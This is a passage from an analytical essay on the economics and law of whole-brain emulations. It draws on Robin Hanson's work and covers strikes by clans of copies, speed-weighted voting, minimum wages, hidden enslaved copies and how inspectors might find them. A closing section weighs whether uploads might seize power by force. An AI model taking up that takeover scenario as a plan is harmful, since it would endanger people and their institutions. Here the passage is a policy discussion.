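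The manager might be a copy who ends within the hour, before any court can punish him. In 1994, Hanson asked which copies should answer for the crimes of one, and suggested in a footnote that the law could hold all of them responsible. It would fine them where possible, and families of copies could insure themselves against one another's behaviour. The manager's fellow copies, or their insurer, would then have a reason to watch him. Courts would also have to run about as fast as the people who used them, because a case that took one calendar month would last more than eighty years for a lawyer running at a thousand times human speed.

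### Strikes by people who can be copied

Copies of one person should find it easy to organise a strike, because they share most of their memories and each can guess what the others will do by asking what she would do herself. Hanson told io9 that clans, which are groups of such copies, may negotiate for their members. Strikers could also go without wages, because in a clan of 1,000, one copy could stay awake to bargain while the other 999 paused at almost no cost.

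The employer can replace the strikers, though. By Hanson's earlier estimate, the second-best clan is only about 3.5 per cent less productive than the best, and each replacement needs almost two days to read the files, which costs 0.5. For work that sells for 102, replacing the strikers would cost about 4 per worker in the first year, so the employer would pay no more than that to end a strike. If the clan's pay already reflects its lead, the strikers can threaten a loss of only 0.5. They could do more damage by stopping the night before a deadline, when the employer doesn't have two days to spare.

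He might also break the strike by running earlier copies of the strikers. If he has an archived copy of the lawyer from last week, he can start her without mentioning the strike. He would have to keep the news from her, because she would probably join if she found out, as the rest of her clan did with only a few more days of experience. A right to refuse copying would stop him, so that right is useful for bargaining as well as for protecting her mind.

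All the clans in a trade would have to strike together, or the employer could hire the others. Hanson expects a thousand clans to earn most wages, so a single trade might have few enough clans for them to agree. But one capable outsider who agreed to be copied could fill every vacancy, as in the original argument for low wages. Strikers could win a large raise only if the law also limited copying.

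Clans might have some influence as shareholders, since Hanson expects them to buy into firms. Hirschman describes how American universities in the early 1970s used their shares to press companies about pollution and racial discrimination instead of selling them. A clan that owned part of a law firm could press it about its managers. But a thousand lawyers who each save 2 a year together save only 2,000 a year, the yearly running cost of twenty lawyers, so their stake would be small for a long time.

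### Votes

If every copy had a vote, people would make copies to win elections. Running a million extra voters at human speed for an hour would cost about 11,400, as much as running 114 workers for a year. Hanson concludes that one em, one vote "works badly", and thinks weighting votes by speed is feasible. Nobody would then gain votes by splitting into copies, because running cost is proportional to speed. The same hardware budget could run one mind at a thousand times human speed or a thousand minds at human speed, and either choice would yield the same number of votes.

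Ems with more hardware would still get more votes. Participants in *Ideas wanted*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong about democracy among ems, disagree over whether this would be fair. One asks whether an em running ten times as fast should have ten times the voting power, since she experiences a four-year term as forty years. Another answers that if ems can buy speed, this roughly means "more power to rich people".

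Speed-weighted voting might suit subsistence workers while they had jobs. Most of them would run fast, so together they could hold most of the votes, and the lawyer running at a thousand times human speed would have as many votes as a thousand humans. But if she retired to 1/200 of human speed, her vote would shrink to a 200,000th of what it had been, just when she most needed a stable government. Paused workers would have no vote. The system would also require checking everyone's speed, which Hanson says would take intrusive monitoring.

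*Ideas wanted* contains several alternatives:

- **Sharing one vote.** Anyone who copies herself splits her vote with the copy. Copying then can't change an election, but a lawyer who is one of a thousand copies has a thousandth of a vote, while a landlord who never copied himself keeps a whole one.
- **Waiting.** New copies can't vote until they have had time to become different from the original, as children wait eighteen years. This would stop people from multiplying just before an election. It would also exclude spurs, who would do most of the work and never live long enough to qualify.
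- **A composite leader.** Everyone contributes memories to a single artificial representative, and duplicates are merged, so having more copies brings no extra influence. The 1994 essay suggests that merging minds would require much more knowledge of the brain than making emulations does.

Whatever the rule, a landlord who could read the lawyer's memories could find out how she had voted. Hanson thinks ems may allow sales of votes and citizenship, so the lawyer might also sell her vote, and even a small payment would matter to someone with 2 a year to spare. A human majority might refuse to give emulations the vote for fear of becoming a minority of voters. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines how mass-produced digital minds could acquire very strong claims to resources and influence.

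### Raising pay by law

The biggest gain workers could win through voice is an end to subsistence pay. Suppose a government requires employers to pay lawyers at least 150 a year. Those who keep their jobs earn 50 more than they need to live on, but many others would gladly do the same work for 102. An employer can therefore hire whoever will rest least, accept an edit, or rent hardware from him at an inflated price. Workers could lose much of the 50 this way.

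A cap on copying would raise pay by making lawyers scarce. If customers spent a fixed total on contracts, a price of 150 would mean about a third fewer lawyers than a price of 102. Employers would have to compete for them, so a threat to quit or strike would be more effective.

The cap would also prevent the missing third from existing, and Hanson assumes those people would have found their lives worth living. In 1994, Hanson compared people who choose many poorer copies over one richer copy to parents who choose children over a life of leisure. Enforcing the cap could also do harm. One participant in *Ideas wanted* predicts that licensing copies would lead to either a huge majority of copies without votes or a huge illegal underworld that the government brutally represses.

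### The case for letting wages fall

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson argues that laws of this kind could lead to slavery. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, whose 2006 explanation of Russian serfdom was much like Domar's. Krugman argued that there is no point in enslaving a man unless free workers earn well above the cost of his upkeep. In his account, serfdom had withered away in Europe by 1300 "from lack of interest", but labour became scarce in Russia once gunpowder had opened the steppe to settlers.

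Hanson sees this as a warning against responding to low em wages with minimum wages or limits on reproduction. In his example, an em costs $10 a year to run and could earn $100, so anyone who ran her in secret and kept her pay would make $90 a year. He would let wages fall to near subsistence, where there is little to gain from enslaving ems, rather than rely on inspecting every computer for hidden slaves.

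But the law doesn't need to catch every offender to deter them. If the police have a chance *p* of catching a hidden owner each year, he can expect no profit once the fine for each worker reaches his yearly profit divided by *p*. The fines below assume that the lawyer's costs are 100 for running and 3 for enforcement, and that coercion doesn't change her output.

| What a year of her work sells for | Hidden owner's yearly profit | Fine needed if police catch 10% a year | Fine needed if police catch 1% a year |
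|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | −1 | none | none |
| 103 | 0 | none | none |
| 110 | 7 | 70 | 700 |
| 150 | 47 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 400 | 297 | 2,970 | 29,700 |
| 1,000 | 897 | 8,970 | 89,700 |

The last row uses Hanson's ratio of ten to one. If the police caught only 1 per cent of offenders a year, the fine would have to be about ninety years' pay for each worker. Many offenders couldn't pay that, so the law would have to threaten them with another penalty, such as prison. But his ratio is extreme, and governments could set a minimum wage between subsistence and ten times subsistence. A minimum of 110 would raise the lawyer's surplus from 2 to 10, and a fine of 700 would be enough. A minimum of 103 would raise her surplus by half without making slavery profitable.

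High wages don't always bring slavery. Slavery exists in rich countries today, but it is rare compared with free work, even though ordinary wages there are many times the cost of bare food and shelter. By Krugman's reasoning, such wages should make the temptation to enslave workers enormous. England's lords also didn't restore serfdom when labour became scarce after the Black Death. Slavery is rare today partly because a captive human is hard to hide and may escape. An emulation on a private computer is much easier to hide, so Hanson's argument depends mainly on how hard it would be to find one that was enslaved.

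There may be easier ways to find hidden workers than inspecting every computer. A hidden lawyer earns nothing until somebody buys her work, so an inspector could investigate firms that sell more contracts than their registered lawyers could have written. The inspector could also look for unexplained use of energy and cooling, which make up about half the cost of running her and would be a thousand times as great for a thousand hidden lawyers. An owner could probably still hide a few. Methods for computing on encrypted data, very slow today, might one day let him run a mind without an inspector being able to tell what the computer was doing. Large-scale slavery would thus be harder to conceal than Hanson's warning suggests, but small-scale slavery might be as hard to find as he fears.

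Victims of illegal copying could help enforce the law if they could report the crime. One participant in *Ideas wanted* proposes that if someone illegally copies himself, the copy should receive his property and legal rights. Another objects that an em may not care which of his copies ends up with them. This objection doesn't apply to a thief who copies a stranger, since he would mind losing his fortune to her copy. But the copy can claim it only if she can get a message past him, so the law might do better to reward customers or hardware suppliers who report him.

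Some hidden workers would be volunteers. Hanson told io9 that the higher the minimum wage, the more eagerly business people would evade it with hidden copies of themselves, and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement. Such a copy would remember agreeing to the work, but she couldn't report mistreatment by her employer without revealing that she is illegal. A government could encourage her to come forward by promising her legal status, but that would weaken a cap on copying, because people could make illegal copies and then have them legalized.

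Hanson's argument also counts against the tax on copies that he recommended in 1994. If the government charged 10 a year for each legal copy of the lawyer, her work would have to sell for about 112, and a hidden owner who didn't pay the tax would make 9. Owners would be about as tempted to hide as under a minimum wage of 112, but the lawyer would get none of the extra money.

Letting wages fall also has a cost. In the post's example, every free worker loses up to $90 a year to protect the people thieves would otherwise copy. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many victims there would be, which the post doesn't estimate. Low wages also wouldn't stop anyone who wanted to own people for reasons other than profit.

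### When a ban on ownership is cheapest

A ban on owning emulations would be easiest to uphold when wages were lowest. When the lawyer's work sells for 102, breaking the ban would be profitable only if threats raised her output by more than the cost of enforcement. Few people would lose money because of the ban, so few would lobby against it. When her work sells for 300, she would be worth 1,970 to an owner, and people who hoped to own her would have a strong reason to oppose the ban. Russia's peasants lost their freedom to move when it became valuable to them, and they had no vote to defend it.

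Someone who thinks legal status wouldn't matter at subsistence wages therefore has little reason to oppose a ban, since it would cost almost nothing while wages stayed there and would already be in force if they rose. Anyone who wants to raise wages has an even stronger reason to establish the ban first, because each raise would increase what a thief could make by breaking it.

### Owning emulations as a danger to humans

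Hanson had another reason for advising against ownership, which doesn't depend on wages. In the 1994 essay, he considers whether uploads might take over by force, refuse to repay their loans and seize other people's capital. He compares this to short people, who could kill all the tall people tonight if they coordinated, but some of their best friends are tall, and they know that blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, as when neighbouring nations go to war, ethnic minorities revolt against governments run by other ethnicities, or slaves rebel. He therefore advises letting uploads live and work with ordinary people, and lend and trade through the same institutions. He warns that treating them as property "might be especially unwise".

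The danger is hard to judge from these examples. Slaves in the American South seldom rebelled, and no revolt ended slavery there, so keeping a group apart and owning its members doesn't reliably lead to a successful uprising. Friendship with humans would also be difficult for fast workers. io9 describes conversation with a human as excruciating for most ems. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, a ten-second remark would seem to last almost three hours.

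Humans and emulations could still share courts, contracts and property law. A worker on subsistence pay has almost no savings to lose if a revolt destroys those institutions. But unlike an owned worker, one who owns herself would lose her legal claim to her own mind, her archive copies and whatever her employer had promised her.
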